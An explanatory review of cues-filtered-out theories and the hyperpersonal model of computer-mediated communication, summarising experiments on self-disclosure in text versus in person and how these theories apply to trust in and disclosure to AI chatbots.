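# Cues-filtered-out theory and the hyperpersonal model as accounts of trust in AI chatbots and disclosure to them

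## What do the two theories say about talking through text?

Computer-mediated communication (CMC) is communication between people through digital channels, most often typed text such as email, chat or discussion board posts. Since the 1970s, psychologists and communication researchers have studied how people communicate when they can read each other's messages but cannot see or hear each other. Cues-filtered-out theories, which came out of this research, hold that a medium without nonverbal cues makes communication less personal. The hyperpersonal model, which Joseph Walther proposed in 1996, holds that text can produce impressions and intimacy that exceed those of comparable meetings in person. Both theories are about communication between people, but researchers now also use them to explain why users trust AI chatbots and confide in them.

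Suppose a man in an online discussion group admits to a stranger that he has run up debts his wife does not know about. Someone who thinks text conveys too little will find this surprising, because the man could not see concern in the stranger's face or hear reassurance in their voice, and people do not usually open up without such signs. The message will seem natural to someone who thinks text protects the writer, since the man could take his time over the wording, did not have to watch the stranger's reaction, and was free to picture a sympathetic reader.

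### Trust, disclosure and too much of either

A social cue is any signal, such as a face, voice, name or wording, from which people judge who they are dealing with and how to behave. Early theorists had only nonverbal signals in mind, but under this wider definition typed text always carries some cues. A stranger online has a screen name, spells well or badly, and answers at noon or at three in the morning. Walther's handbook chapter *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations* cites interviews in which online daters drew sweeping conclusions about people from spelling mistakes and the time a message arrived.

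Self-disclosure means telling another person about oneself. Researchers measure its breadth (how much a person tells) and its depth (how private the matter is). A man who describes his job, his back pain and his holiday plans adds breadth, and if he also admits to hidden debts, he adds depth. The idea of depth comes from social penetration theory, Altman and Taylor's 1973 account of how relationships develop. In that theory, partners' personal knowledge of each other indicates how far their relationship has gone. Walther and Burgoon (1992) point out in *Relational Communication in Computer-Mediated Interaction* that people expect less depth early in an ongoing relationship than later. A confession to a stranger therefore needs some explaining in any medium.

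Trust is the willingness to rely on someone despite the risk of being harmed by doing so. It overlaps with disclosure, because telling a secret gives the listener some power over the teller. Walther and Burgoon list self-disclosure among the verbal signs of trust, alongside a pattern they call vulnerability, in which people let someone else control an outcome that could leave them worse off. But people can disclose without trusting, or trust without disclosing. Someone may confess to a stranger because they never expect to depend on him, or may follow the stranger's advice about consolidating loans without revealing that they have any. Evidence about either disclosure or trust is therefore weak evidence about the other.

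Over-trust means relying on a system or a person more than its actual reliability or loyalty warrants. Over-disclosure means telling more than one would if one understood who receives the information and what may follow. Judging either requires a benchmark outside the conversation. An experiment can show that people tell more in text than in person, but that only compares two media. The man might tell the stranger far more than he tells his own brother and be right to, since the stranger has no way of reaching his wife. He might also tell the stranger a single fact and regret it, if the message carries his name and anyone can search the group's archive. To call a disclosure excessive, one has to know who had access to it and what the speaker would have said had he known that. The theories that follow compare text with face-to-face talk, so they can predict whether people will trust or disclose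 more in one than in the other, but not whether they will do so too much.

### Three accounts of what text leaves out

In 1987 Mary Culnan and Lynne Markus gathered several existing accounts under the phrase "cues filtered out", and the name stuck. Culnan and Markus, as quoted by Walther and Burgoon, found that all of these accounts assume that technology removes cues present when people meet in person, that different media remove different cues, and that replacing a meeting with a mediated exchange changes people and their relations in predictable ways. Beyond those assumptions, the accounts have less in common than readers might expect from the shared label.

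Short, Williams and Christie developed social presence theory, the oldest of the cues-filtered-out theories, in 1976 to compare forms of teleconferencing. Hiltz, Johnson and Agle applied it to computers two years later. Social presence was originally defined as the degree to which the other person, and consequently the relationship, is salient in an interaction. More loosely, it is the sense of dealing with a warm, involved other. Facial expression, gaze, posture, dress and tone of voice carry much of what people convey about how they stand with each other. The theory argues that without these cues, people have fewer reminders that somebody is there, so they pay less attention to the other person, write more impersonally, and experience less warmth and involvement. Short, Williams and Christie treated presence as a property of the medium, so one could in principle rank media by it, with typed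 text near the bottom. On this account, little in a text exchange would make the man with the debts feel that anyone was listening, and he would be more likely to stick to practical matters. The prediction that he would stick to practical matters is an inference, because the theory concerns warmth and involvement and has no separate term for what people reveal.

The hypothesis of missing social context cues concerns the loss of different signals, those that keep behaviour in line. In *Social Psychological Aspects of Computer-Mediated Communication*, Kiesler, Siegel and McGuire (1984) considered signals such as who sits at the head of the table, who has a secretary and a printed letterhead, and who stares or raises his voice. Text carried none of these, and email in 1984 had hardly any etiquette to replace them. They argued that writers would pay less attention to their audience and more to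 the message. Writers would also feel anonymous and become less aware of themselves, a state close to deindividuation, the loss of self-awareness that people can undergo in a group. They noted that the computer manual at their own university had to remind users that they were addressing people, not the machine.

Kiesler and colleagues had groups of three students work on a choice-dilemma problem, a standard task in which a group must agree on how much risk someone should take. Each group met once in person, once by computer under their own names, and once by computer anonymously. In two further experiments, the researchers changed the software, making people take turns in one and using email in the other. Groups on computers took longer to agree, shared the talking more evenly, and moved further from their members' starting positions. They also produced more "uninhibited verbal behavior",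 which the researchers measured by counting remarks that contained swearing, insults, name-calling or hostility.

Disinhibition, meaning reduced restraint in what a person says or does, thus entered the study of CMC as a finding about rudeness. The experiments did not measure self-disclosure. Their transcripts of groups arguing over a risk problem cannot show whether the restraint that stops a man from swearing at a colleague also stops him from admitting his debts. Kiesler and colleagues offered three explanations of their results: people coordinated badly without nods and murmurs of assent, groups lacked anyone who could take the lead, or the medium depersonalised its users. They said that their data could not tell these apart. Of the three, only depersonalisation would plausibly make people both ruder and more willing to confide. If people swore because a slow and clumsy discussion had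 annoyed them, the result gives no reason to expect that they would also disclose more about themselves.

Sproull and Kiesler (1986), in *Reducing Social Context Cues*, tested the hypothesis at a Fortune 500 company, using questionnaires and employees' actual messages. They looked for self-absorption, status levelling and uninhibited behaviour, and concluded that fewer context cues had "substantial deregulating effects on communication". They also found that much of what people sent by email was information they would not have conveyed through any other medium. This finding is more relevant to disclosure than counts of insults are, because it suggests that people use text to tell each other things they would not otherwise have said. But it covers information of any kind, so an office rumour would count as much as a private trouble.

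Media richness theory is the odd one out in the group. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, asked why organisations process information at all, and gave two answers. One is uncertainty, the lack of an answer to a clear question, as in a game of twenty questions. The other is equivocality, where several readings of a situation compete and nobody is sure what to ask. Whether a firm should buy a rival is a question of that kind: more data will not settle it, and managers have to talk until they share a view. Richness, in their definition, is "the ability of information to change understanding within a time interval". Four features of a medium determine it:

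- how quickly feedback comes back;
- how many cues and channels the medium carries;
- how far a message can address one particular person;
- how varied its language can be, from natural speech down to bare figures.

Daft and Lengel used these features to rank face-to-face talk highest, followed by the telephone, personal documents such as letters and memos, impersonal documents, and numeric reports. They argue that managers do best when they use rich media for equivocal matters and lean media for routine ones.

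A confession of hidden debts could count as an equivocal message, since the reader may take it as a plea for advice, comfort or a loan. Stretched that far, the theory implies that the man should confess by telephone or in person. But Daft and Lengel were explaining how managers come to understand each other efficiently, and a rule about which medium suits a message doesn't predict what someone will say once he is already typing. Hancock, Thom-Santelli and Ritchie made a similar stretch in 2004 when they reasoned that lies are equivocal and that liars should therefore prefer rich media. Their diary study did not support this: people lied most by telephone, and no more face to face than by instant message. According to Walther, their explanation was that people avoid lying where a record remains. The theory's four features don't cover whether a medium keeps a record, which matters for confessions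 as much as for lies.

The ranking also works poorly for email, the medium the debate was mostly about. Among older media, the four features rise and fall together, so a single scale works. Walther and Parks objected in 2002 that email breaks this pattern. It carries few cues, but it can be fast when both people are online, allows natural language, and can be as personal as the writer likes. Because no single value of richness fits email, the theory makes no definite prediction for most typed conversation.

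### Reserved or unrestrained

The older family of theories leads to two different predictions about the man with the debts. If text lowers social presence, he feels that he is writing to nobody in particular and stays reserved. If text removes the cues that normally hold him back, he says more than he would in person and cares less about how it is received. *Computer mediated communication*, an overview, lists Kiesler and Sproull's work separately as social disinhibition theory. The separate name is useful because the disagreement is easy to miss under the umbrella label.

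In Walther's summary, the missing-context hypothesis holds that people in text become self-focused, uninhibited, belligerent and resistant to influence. Someone who resists influence is unlikely to rely on a stranger's advice, so this hypothesis implies that people will disclose more but rely less. Social presence theory, which predicts cooler contact, suggests less of both. A study that finds people disclosing more in text would therefore count against social presence theory, at least as a theory of disclosure, but not against the missing-context hypothesis.

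Kiesler and colleagues also added a qualification that later summaries tend to leave out. They expected the effect of impersonal contact to depend on how people already got along. It might polarise a group already in conflict and make its members more aggressive, but in a friendly group it "could reduce self-consciousness and promote intimacy". Colleagues had told them of students who would email a professor for help, or approach someone for a date, more readily than they would ask in person. The founding paper of cues-filtered-out theory thus contained two ingredients of the hyperpersonal model, lowered self-consciousness and heightened intimacy, twelve years before that model appeared, though only as speculation supported by a few anecdotes.

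### Words in place of gestures

Walther and Burgoon objected more generally that the cues-filtered-out theories set no limits on when their effects should occur. If the effects come from the medium's narrow capacity, they should appear however well people know each other and however long they have been talking. Yet field studies found more social and emotional content in CMC than laboratory studies did. Walther and Burgoon suspected that time limits explained the difference. Typing is slow, so in a session of fixed length people on computers exchange fewer messages than people in a room. When studies set no time limit, both groups exchanged the same number of messages. Some of the coldness that researchers had attributed to text might have arisen because people had not yet said much to each other.

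Walther turned this suspicion into social information processing theory in 1992. He assumes that people want to form impressions of others and to be liked by them, whatever medium they use. When they lack gestures and tone, they convey the same social meaning through the wording, style and timing of their messages. Walther gives far more weight to ordinary language than to typed smiley faces, although many readers took this claim to be about the smileys. He also argues that impressions and relationships take longer to build through text, because a line of text carries a fraction of the information that the same line carries when spoken in person. Walther and Burgoon describe text as differing from talk "in rate but not in kind".

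They expected warmth between people who meet in person to rise fast and then level off. In text, they expected it to start lower and climb steadily until it reached the same level after many exchanges. Their own experiment with groups of three broadly supported this convergence. They expected the depth of the relationship, which disclosure indicates, to start at the same point in both media and rise at the same steady rate. On this theory, the man is about as unlikely to confess to a new acquaintance in text as in a waiting room, and after some months of correspondence he is about as likely to confess as he would be to a friend he sees in person.

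A 2005 experiment by Walther, Loh and Granka directly tested the claim that words in text can convey what gestures convey in person. Pairs discussed a controversial issue either in person or by live chat. The researchers privately told one member of each pair to act more or less friendly, in any way they chose, and the other member later rated how warm that person had been. In person, tone of voice affected the ratings most, followed by bodily movement, while choice of words had no significant effect. In chat, particular kinds of wording affected the ratings, and they accounted for at least as much of the variation as voice and movement did in person. This strongly supports the claim, because participants used wording to convey the same degrees of warmth when they couldn't use voice or movement.

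The theory is vaguer about time. Walther admits that it contains two explanations for the delay. Each message may carry less information, so even an unbroken chat should lag behind a spoken conversation. Or the delay may come from people's habit of using text in scattered bursts over days, so someone who types for hours on end would avoid most of it. Researchers have tested the theory under both explanations without deciding between them.

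### The hyperpersonal model

Social information processing theory explains how communication through text can eventually match meeting in person, but not why it might surpass it. Walther (1996), in *Computer-Mediated Communication*, gave four reasons why it might, one for each element of communication: the receiver, the sender, the channel and feedback.

When receivers read a stranger's messages without seeing or hearing the person, they fill the gaps in what they know, and if the first clues are good, they tend to fill them with favourable assumptions. This is called idealisation. Walther took the original mechanism from the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE), which Lea and Spears published in 1992. According to SIDE, people who cannot see each other stop attending to individual differences, and if they believe they belong to the same group, they overestimate how alike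 they are and like each other more for it. In a forum for people in debt, the man would assume on very little evidence that his correspondent was like him. Walther counts SIDE as a fourth cues-filtered-out theory because its original form allowed for attachment to a group through text, but not for personal relationships. He has since widened the receiver's part of his own model, so that idealisation can also start from a stereotype about personality or a vague resemblance to somebody the receiver once knew.

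Idealisation depends on that good beginning. The more general claim is that readers exaggerate their impressions, whether good or bad. AURA Lab's *Hyperpersonal Model*, an overview from a university research group, cites a 2001 experiment by Hancock and Dunham in which people who had met through text held less detailed but more extreme impressions of their partners than people who had met in person. This is what one would expect from the receiver's part of the model.

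Senders can choose what to show in text because the other person sees only what they type, and not the interruptions, blushes, stumbles over words and badly timed glances they would notice in person. Walther calls this selective self-presentation. It includes self-disclosure, since people decide which private matters to reveal and can use them to bring another person closer. Studies that Walther cites found that strangers devote a larger share of their remarks to disclosures and personal questions in text than in person. Some of that may be necessity, because a screen name doesn't reveal a person's age or mood, so people have to ask. But the disclosures are also more intimate, which Walther sees as a hint of strategy.

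Much of what people do to be liked involves no disclosure. In a 2010 experiment, Walther and four colleagues asked one member of each online pair to make the other like or dislike them in a conversation about hamburgers. Differences in liking were associated with how often that person agreed with the partner and whether they shared the partner's view of the partner's favourite hamburger. Presenting oneself selectively can also change the presenter. In 2008, Gonzales and Hancock asked people to describe their experiences in a way that would make them seem extraverted or introverted. Some wrote their answers in a blog that others could presumably read, and others wrote in a private document. The blog writers later rated their own personalities more in the direction they had been assigned than the private writers did.

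The hyperpersonal model and the missing-context hypothesis can both predict that people will disclose personal information through text, but they explain it differently. Kiesler and her colleagues describe uninhibited writers who lose sight of their audience and disclose impulsively, whereas Walther describes writers who keep their audience in mind and compose their messages carefully. Measuring how much people disclose won't distinguish between these explanations, but recording how they write might.

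Text lets a writer compose his messages. He can pause without an awkward silence, delete a sentence, and send only the version he is content with. He also has attention to spare because he need not monitor his own face, the other person's reactions or the room. Walther (2007), in *Selective self-presentation in computer-mediated communication*, tested this by recording students as they typed. The students believed they were about to join a discussion, with delays between messages, with one of three partners: a prestigious professor, described at length; a high-school pupil in a different state, also described at length and made to sound rather undesirable as a partner; or a fellow college student, identified only by name. Separate participants rated how attractive each would be as a partner, and others judged how much affection the messages expressed.

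Students deleted, backspaced and inserted more when the partner was more desirable, and raters found the more heavily edited messages more affectionate. Other predictions failed. Students did not report being more mindful when they wrote to a more attractive partner, and they did not spend longer on the message. Male students also reversed the main pattern when they thought they were writing to a male high-school pupil, editing more and expressing more affection than they did to a male peer or a professor. Walther suggests that they were overcompensating for not looking forward to the conversation, and describes the results as "partially supporting" the model.

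That verdict seems fair, and the support covers only part of the model. The study shows that people use the delete key to adjust how warm they sound, which fits careful composition better than writing whatever comes to mind. It covered only opening messages to partners who never appeared, so it can't show whether a recipient would have idealised the writer, and it had no comparison with speech. The reversal among the men raises another problem, because if people may edit more both for a partner they admire and for one they would rather avoid, the model needs an independent way to predict which will happen.

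Walther originally argued, in 1996, that delayed messaging, such as email, had an advantage over live exchange because it removed time pressure. He drew on research on meetings, where people with limited time together keep to the task and neglect each other. People who write when it suits them have time to chat. That same year, Roberts, Smith and Pollock reported from observation and interviews that people who entered live chat rooms and multiplayer games became sociable very quickly. Ten years later, Peña and Hancock found that players of a live sword-fighting game exchanged more social and emotional remarks than remarks about the game, even during duels. Walther accepts that many live systems are sociable, at least where people come to socialise, but adds that nobody has tested his argument about time pressure since he made it. These findings don't challenge the claim about editing, because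 people in a live chat can still rewrite a line before sending it, though the other person may be waiting.

The last part of the model, feedback, links the other three. A reader who has idealised a writer replies as if he were that ideal person, and the writer begins to act the part in response. Walther borrowed this mechanism from a 1977 telephone experiment by Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid. They showed each man a photograph, supposedly of the woman he was about to talk to. Some men saw an attractive woman and others an unattractive one, but the photographs were unrelated to the women on the phone. The expectation changed both how the men behaved and how the women came across to raters who heard only the recordings. Psychologists call this behavioural confirmation. In the case of the debts, the stranger takes the confession as a sign of honesty and replies with respect, and the man, now seen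 as honest, tells him the rest.

Behavioural confirmation, the feedback loop in the hyperpersonal model, differs from reciprocity, the tendency to answer a disclosure with one that seems equally private. Reciprocity requires both people to reveal something, while the loop can run on one person's disclosures and the other's flattering expectations. Researchers have tested the loop less than the other parts of the model. In 2011 Walther, Liang and colleagues repeated Gonzales and Hancock's blog experiment and gave some participants feedback that confirmed the personality they had performed. Those participants afterwards described themselves in more extreme terms than participants who received no feedback, which shows that two parts of the model, self-presentation and feedback, have a stronger effect together than apart.

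Walther lists the integrity of the hyperpersonal model as a whole, with all four parts together, among the things researchers have neglected. AURA Lab objects that the model does not always specify when one mechanism outweighs another. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the model outside its original setting. The model does not predict how much of the effect should remain if a partner can give feedback but does not present itself selectively, or if a reader idealises but never edits.

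Walther and Whitty (2020), in *Language, Psychology, and New New Media*, revisited the hyperpersonal model after twenty-five years. They describe it as a product of the 1990s internet, when systems carried only text and people had to put into words what they would otherwise have shown. They argue that some settings still meet those conditions, and that the model's principles also extend to social media that combine writing with pictures and other channels. Their main illustration is deceptive online romance, including scams in which a criminal courts someone through messages. The mechanism that explains unusually warm relationships also explains these harmful ones. The scammer presents himself selectively and edits what he sends, the victim fills the gaps with affection, and each warm reply reinforces the character he is playing, even if he means none of what he writes. The victim then trusts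 him more than his loyalty warrants, and confides things they would never have told him if he had used his real identity.

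## How well did the theories predict what people tell each other?

Social presence theory implies that people disclose less in text than in person, while the missing-context hypothesis and the hyperpersonal model both imply that they disclose more. In *Reflecting on Connecting*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), Ruppel and colleagues (2017) found that people disclosed more face to face. Across 25 studies, the correlation between meeting in person and disclosing more was .211, and for text in particular it was .219, according to *Not such fast friends?* (Leckfor, Wood and colleagues, 2025). The medium therefore accounts for between four and five per cent of the variation in disclosure, which is a modest effect in the direction social presence theory implies.

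The overall correlation of .211 combines experiments with surveys. The experiments alone give a correlation of only .037, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.108 to .180, so they are compatible with a small advantage for either medium. The correlation for the surveys alone must therefore be above .211. Surveys usually ask people how much they tell partners they already have, and Scott and Fullwood (2020) note in *Does recent research evidence support the hyperpersonal model of online impression management?* that many of the relationships in the meta-analysis existed beforehand and ran through several media at once. Someone who tells his brother more over dinner than he tells an acquaintance by email may simply be closer to his brother. Experiments that assign strangers to a medium at random avoid this problem, so they are the better test of how text affects disclosure.

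The result also depended on how researchers measured disclosure and on the type of CMC. According to Scott and Fullwood, the advantage of meeting in person was greater for depth than for breadth, and people disclosed more by video than by text. Both findings fit poorly with the hyperpersonal model, which is mainly a claim about intimacy. But the reviews disagree. Kim and Dindia pooled 11 studies in 2011 and found no difference between the media, though results varied widely from study to study. A 2012 literature review that Scott and Fullwood cite found that disclosure in text was deeper but not broader. Ruppel and colleagues concluded that the main theories had mixed support and needed to address self-disclosure more explicitly.

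An average near zero can also result from combining experiments in which text clearly raised disclosure with others in which it lowered it. Explaining the difference requires looking at what people did in particular experiments.

### What counts as a disclosure

In the first of three studies reported in *Self-disclosure in computer-mediated communication* (Joinson, 2001), people who held a discussion by live chat volunteered significantly more about themselves than people who held one in person. In the second, as Joinson and Paine describe in *Self-disclosure, Privacy and the Internet*, everyone used chat, but those who also had a video link disclosed only about as much as people talking face to face.

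Joinson's explanation was that people who cannot be seen pay more attention to their own thoughts and feelings and worry less about how they come across. Kiesler and colleagues described a similar disinhibition, but they expected people at a keyboard to become less aware of themselves, whereas Joinson expected them to become more aware of their thoughts and feelings and less aware only of their public image.

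Joinson counted disclosures in transcripts, but these can be hard to identify. Joinson and Paine give the example of someone who says they are the world's worst cook. This could be a disclosure, a plea for help or self-mockery, and researchers can only tell which from the rest of the conversation. They also have to decide whether to count answers to questions such as "how old are you?" or only what people offer unasked.

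That second decision matters because people ask more questions in text. Tidwell and Walther (2002) had 158 students talk to a stranger of the opposite sex, either by computer or in person. They drew on uncertainty reduction theory, which holds that people want to predict how a stranger will behave. In person, people can learn a good deal by watching, but in text they have to ask questions or disclose something about themselves. As expected, the students who talked by computer devoted more of their conversation to questions and disclosures, and their questions were more intimate.

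In *From Perception to Behavior*, Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock (2013) dispute the claim, made by many later writers, that this experiment is evidence that people also disclose more intimate things in text. Tidwell and Walther had sorted disclosures into three layers taken from social penetration theory: a peripheral layer of biographical facts, an intermediate layer of attitudes and opinions, and a core of needs and fears. The pairs who met in person made more disclosures in both the peripheral and intermediate layers than the pairs who used text. They also made the only core disclosures, though very few.

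Jiang and colleagues add that the three-layer scheme conflates the kind of statement with how private it is, because it ranks emotions above opinions and opinions above facts. One of their examples, "The weather just sucked", expresses a feeling but is hardly private. Another, "My parents got divorced two years ago", is a fact that many people would keep from a stranger. Tidwell and Walther's experiment is therefore decent evidence that people disclose more often in text, but very weak evidence that they disclose anything deeper.

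### When the partner confides first

When both people in a conversation can say whatever they like, researchers can't tell whether one is responding to the other's disclosure or would have opened up anyway. Jiang and colleagues therefore replaced one partner with a confederate, an assistant who poses as a fellow participant and follows a script. They predicted that readers, with little else to go on, would take a personal story as more intimate than listeners would, as the receiver's part of the hyperpersonal model suggests. They expected those readers to then reciprocate with something more private of their own.

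Each participant worked with one of two female confederates on ten survival tips for new college students, either in a meeting room or over AOL Instant Messenger. They took turns, and the confederate went first. Her tips were always the same, but her reasons for the third and fourth depended on the condition. In one version, she recommended eating well because new students tend to gain fifteen pounds, and exercising because it relieves stress. In the other, she said that she had gained twenty pounds on dormitory food and someone had asked if she was pregnant, and that she had taken up yoga while her parents were divorcing. Thirty independent judges had confirmed that the second version was far more intimate.

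The researchers recruited 85 students. They dropped five who suspected the confederate and one who didn't finish the questionnaire, leaving 79. Coders divided what the participants said into 2,142 statements. About half disclosed something about the speaker, and the coders rated how private each disclosure was on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages for the four conditions were as follows.

| | In person, partner did not confide | In person, partner confided | Text, partner did not confide | Text, partner confided |
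|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of disclosure, adjusted for how much the participant said | 2.57 | 3.13 | 3.28 | 4.23 |
| How intimate the participant found the partner's disclosures | 2.74 | 5.10 | 2.34 | 5.72 |
| Probability that a disclosure was relatively intimate | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Participants disclosed more often in text than in person (an average of 3.72 against 2.84), whether or not the confederate had confided in them. A disclosure in text was also about twice as likely to be relatively intimate as one made in person (0.16 against 0.07) if the confederate had confided, but no more likely if she had not. Across both versions of the script, the likelihood that a disclosure would be relatively intimate was 0.07 in both media.

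This is the most informative experiment on the question, but the evidence for the chain is weaker than the table suggests. In the first step, readers rated the same story as more intimate than listeners did (5.72 against 5.10), but the difference has a p-value of .07, which misses the usual threshold of .05. Jiang and colleagues accepted it because they had predicted its direction and so used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in that direction and is easier to pass. Where the confederate had not confided, participants in text made less intimate disclosures than participants in person (0.03 against 0.07). This difference also has a p-value of .07, but the researchers reported it as no difference. Each choice is defensible under their rules. But a reader who treats the two results alike would conclude either that both effects are doubtful, or that text also makes people more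 guarded with a partner who keeps things impersonal.

The measure of intimacy is also coarse. Because 91 per cent of disclosures received the lowest rating, the researchers split the scale at its median of 1 and counted every higher rating as intimate. The average rating was 1.07, so almost nothing can have scored higher than 2. The effect is based on 92 statements, such as "I bankrupted my checking account in my freshman year". It shows people becoming somewhat more personal with a stranger, but it does not show them making confessions.

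The first step has another possible explanation. The confederates had trained to keep a neutral face when they met participants in person. A woman who mentions her parents' divorce without visible feeling may seem to confide less than if she had typed the same words, because a reader can imagine the feeling. If so, the result may reflect the confederates' neutral expressions as much as face-to-face talk in general. The confederates also kept to a script, so the experiment could not show whether disclosures keep escalating as partners respond to each other, as the hyperpersonal model's feedback loop would require.

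### Asking questions, and being seen

Schouten, Valkenburg and Peter (2009), in *An Experimental Test of Processes Underlying Self-Disclosure in Computer-Mediated Communication*, assigned 81 male-female pairs to text chat, chat with a webcam, or a meeting in person. Pairs who met in person disclosed the least. The researchers tested four rival explanations: how people presented themselves, how similar they felt to their partner, how self-aware they were, and how many direct questions they asked. Only direct questions explained the difference, as people at computers asked more of them and therefore disclosed more to each other.

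Selective self-presentation is the sender's part of the hyperpersonal model, perceived similarity is close to what the receiver's part describes, and self-awareness is Joinson's explanation. None of these explained the extra disclosure, although the theories had correctly predicted it. The explanation that held up, question-asking, came from uncertainty reduction theory. However, questions cannot easily account for what Joinson found if the disclosures Joinson called spontaneous are the ones nobody had asked for.

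Antheunis, Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Attraction*, tested what happens when chat partners can see each other. They too had 81 mixed pairs in the same three conditions. The two papers apparently report on the same people, so they should count as one experiment. Partners who saw each other on live video disclosed as much as partners who only typed, and both groups disclosed more than pairs who talked in person. (Scott and Fullwood wrongly cite this paper as showing more disclosure in text than by video.) Antheunis and colleagues concluded that being invisible could not be what makes people open up.

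That contradicts Joinson's second study, where a video link removed the effect. A more recent experiment, described in AlphaGalileo's *Self-Disclosure in the Era of Video Communication and Embodied Virtual Reality*, supports Joinson's finding, at least on video. In it, 72 pairs discussed personal topics through four media, and video did not differ noticeably from meeting in person. When the same people met in virtual reality behind unrealistic avatars, they disclosed 1.5 times more about their feelings than they did face to face.

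Time may explain the odd result. Antheunis and colleagues gave both computer groups 24 minutes and the pairs who met in person 12. If the extra minutes produced some of the extra disclosure, they would have done so equally in the webcam and text groups, and being seen would appear to make no difference. The measure may also be unreliable, because participants rated how much their partner had told them about one list of topics and asked them about another, and three topics (relationships, secrets and going out) were on both lists. Someone who remembers a long talk about relationships will probably give high ratings for both, which makes questions and disclosures look more closely linked than they were.

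Visibility may also matter only in combination with other conditions. *The benign online disinhibition effect* reports an experiment on anonymity, invisibility and lack of eye contact, in which total self-disclosure depended on how the three were combined. Together with earlier work on online hostility, the results suggest that the conditions that lead people to confide differ from those that lead them to be abusive. The early research counted insults and left open whether the same loss of restraint would lead to confessions, but it probably would not, or not reliably.

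### Support for the rest of the hyperpersonal model

Scott and Fullwood find that some of the hyperpersonal model's other predictions have more support than its prediction about disclosure. In one experiment, judges rated students' requests to meet a professor as more polite when the students emailed than when they left a voicemail, presumably because they could revise an email. People with low self-esteem preferred email to a meeting for risky messages such as a request for a pay rise. In a study of online dating, pairs who first met by text liked each other more when they later met in person than pairs who first met by video.

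Most of this evidence concerns the sender, and it suggests that people use text to make a better impression and sometimes succeed. But in several experiments, strangers who got to know each other in person reported more liking, closeness and enjoyment than strangers who typed. Control over a message also doesn't guarantee a good impression, since spelling mistakes on dating sites make people seem less attractive and less intelligent. Scott and Fullwood conclude that the model still holds in many situations but needs revising, or clearer limits, where people use pictures and video or can check a person's claims against what others have posted. The model was made for private exchanges of text between two people. In that setting, there is fairly good support for its account of how people present themselves, but not for its account of why they disclose.

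### Short sessions between strangers

Defenders of text object that experiments favouring in-person meetings give people too little time. Walther and Burgoon faulted earlier research for ignoring time and the way relationships develop. Most experiments put strangers together for one short session, which puts text at a disadvantage. Leckfor and colleagues cite research showing that typing words on a phone can take up to three times as long as saying them. At that rate, a pair texting for twelve minutes would exchange only as many words as a pair talking in person for four.

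The objection is sound, but giving people extra time to type has not consistently reversed the results. Leckfor and colleagues list experiments in which people who typed had between 20 and 67 per cent more time and still felt less close to their partners. In another experiment, people who typed had twice as long and observers counted fewer disclosures, yet the participants described their disclosures as equally deep. Ruppel and colleagues checked whether the length of an interaction affected the difference between media, but it is not among the three factors they reported as affecting it. Jiang and colleagues made perhaps the fairest comparison by letting each pair finish the task. This took 21.5 minutes on average in text and 9.5 in person, and the confederates said about the same number of words in both.

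Studying strangers can also make the hyperpersonal model look more accurate than it is. People read a lot into small clues when they have no others, and Jiang and colleagues accept that people may do this less with a partner they know. They add that people tend to answer one disclosure promptly with another in first meetings, while friends can let months pass. A single-session study may therefore underestimate how warm text conversations can become and overestimate how much people read into them.

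Leckfor and colleagues deliberately gave 286 pairs of strangers the same amount of time to talk, 36 minutes, either by text message or in person. The pairs discussed either increasingly personal questions or small-talk topics. On a nine-point scale, people who met in person rated the depth of their own disclosures at 5.96 on average, and people who texted at 4.95. Because both groups had equal time, the study cannot separate the effect of the medium from that of slow typing, as the researchers acknowledge. The topics made a larger difference, with average ratings of 6.17 for the personal questions and 4.73 for small talk. Pairs who texted about the personal questions reported slightly deeper disclosure than pairs who made small talk in person (5.43 against 5.04).

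One fairly firm conclusion to carry over is that how private a conversation becomes depends more on what the partner says and asks than on the medium alone. This does not hold for how often people talk about themselves. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, text raised the frequency of disclosure by about 31 per cent and a confiding partner raised it by about 26 per cent, so the medium mattered at least as much. Knowing that the man with the hidden debts is typing gives some reason to expect that he will talk about himself. Whether he will mention the debts is easier to guess from what his correspondent says, particularly whether the correspondent has asked about money or admitted to owing some.

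## What do the theories predict when the partner is a chatbot?

A man who tells a chatbot about his debts, rather than telling his brother over dinner, is typing instead of talking, and he is addressing a machine instead of a person. The cues-filtered-out theories and the hyperpersonal model deal only with the switch from talking to typing, because they assume a human reader. Applying either theory to a chatbot therefore takes an extra assumption about how people respond to machines.

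Writers on AI sometimes leave out that assumption. Jiang's (2024) conceptual essay *Self-Disclosure to AI* explains why people may overshare with AI by citing research on anonymity and reduced social presence, most of which concerns people communicating with other people. Text also has only a small effect on disclosure, so if people confide far more in chatbots than in their friends, typing alone is unlikely to be the reason.

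To isolate the effect of the partner, researchers have to keep the channel the same. Hendriks, Ou and colleagues did this in *The Power of Computer-Mediated Communication Theories* (2020) with 159 people recruited through business contacts of a Dutch company that designs chatbots. Each participant watched a 45-second video of a text chat about returning a product and imagined being the customer. Only the opening line differed between versions. It introduced the partner as a chatbot, as an employee, or not at all. On a seven-point scale of social presence, the self-declared chatbot scored 4.32, the unidentified partner 5.11 and the employee 5.14. Satisfaction with the service did not differ significantly.

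One word in the greeting made the same text feel noticeably less warm. The participants only watched a chat, and the researchers measured neither trust nor disclosure, so the result provides little evidence about confiding. But it poses a problem for the original social presence theory, which treated presence as a property of the medium. Here presence changed with what people believed about the partner, even though the medium stayed the same.

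### Cues that nobody filtered out

When the man emails his brother, he can't see whether his brother frowns at the screen. A chatbot doesn't frown, so the text isn't hiding one. This distinction is central to the typology in Xu and Liao's *Explicating Cues* (2020). Researchers on CMC and on human-computer interaction study many of the same cues, including voice, gaze, group membership, wording and the timing of replies. CMC researchers treat these cues as information from a person that is partly lost on the way, while human-computer interaction researchers treat them as features that designers build into a machine. "Filtered out" is therefore a misleading description of a text chatbot, whose developers decided how many cues to put in.

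Social presence theory's ranking of media doesn't help when the partner is a chatbot, because a friendly chatbot may seem warmer than a curt email from a colleague, though both are text. The theory's central claim can still apply. People feel more warmth when a partner seems more present and involved and, by extension, trust and disclose more. They should therefore place little trust in a plain chatbot that identifies itself as one, and disclose little to it.

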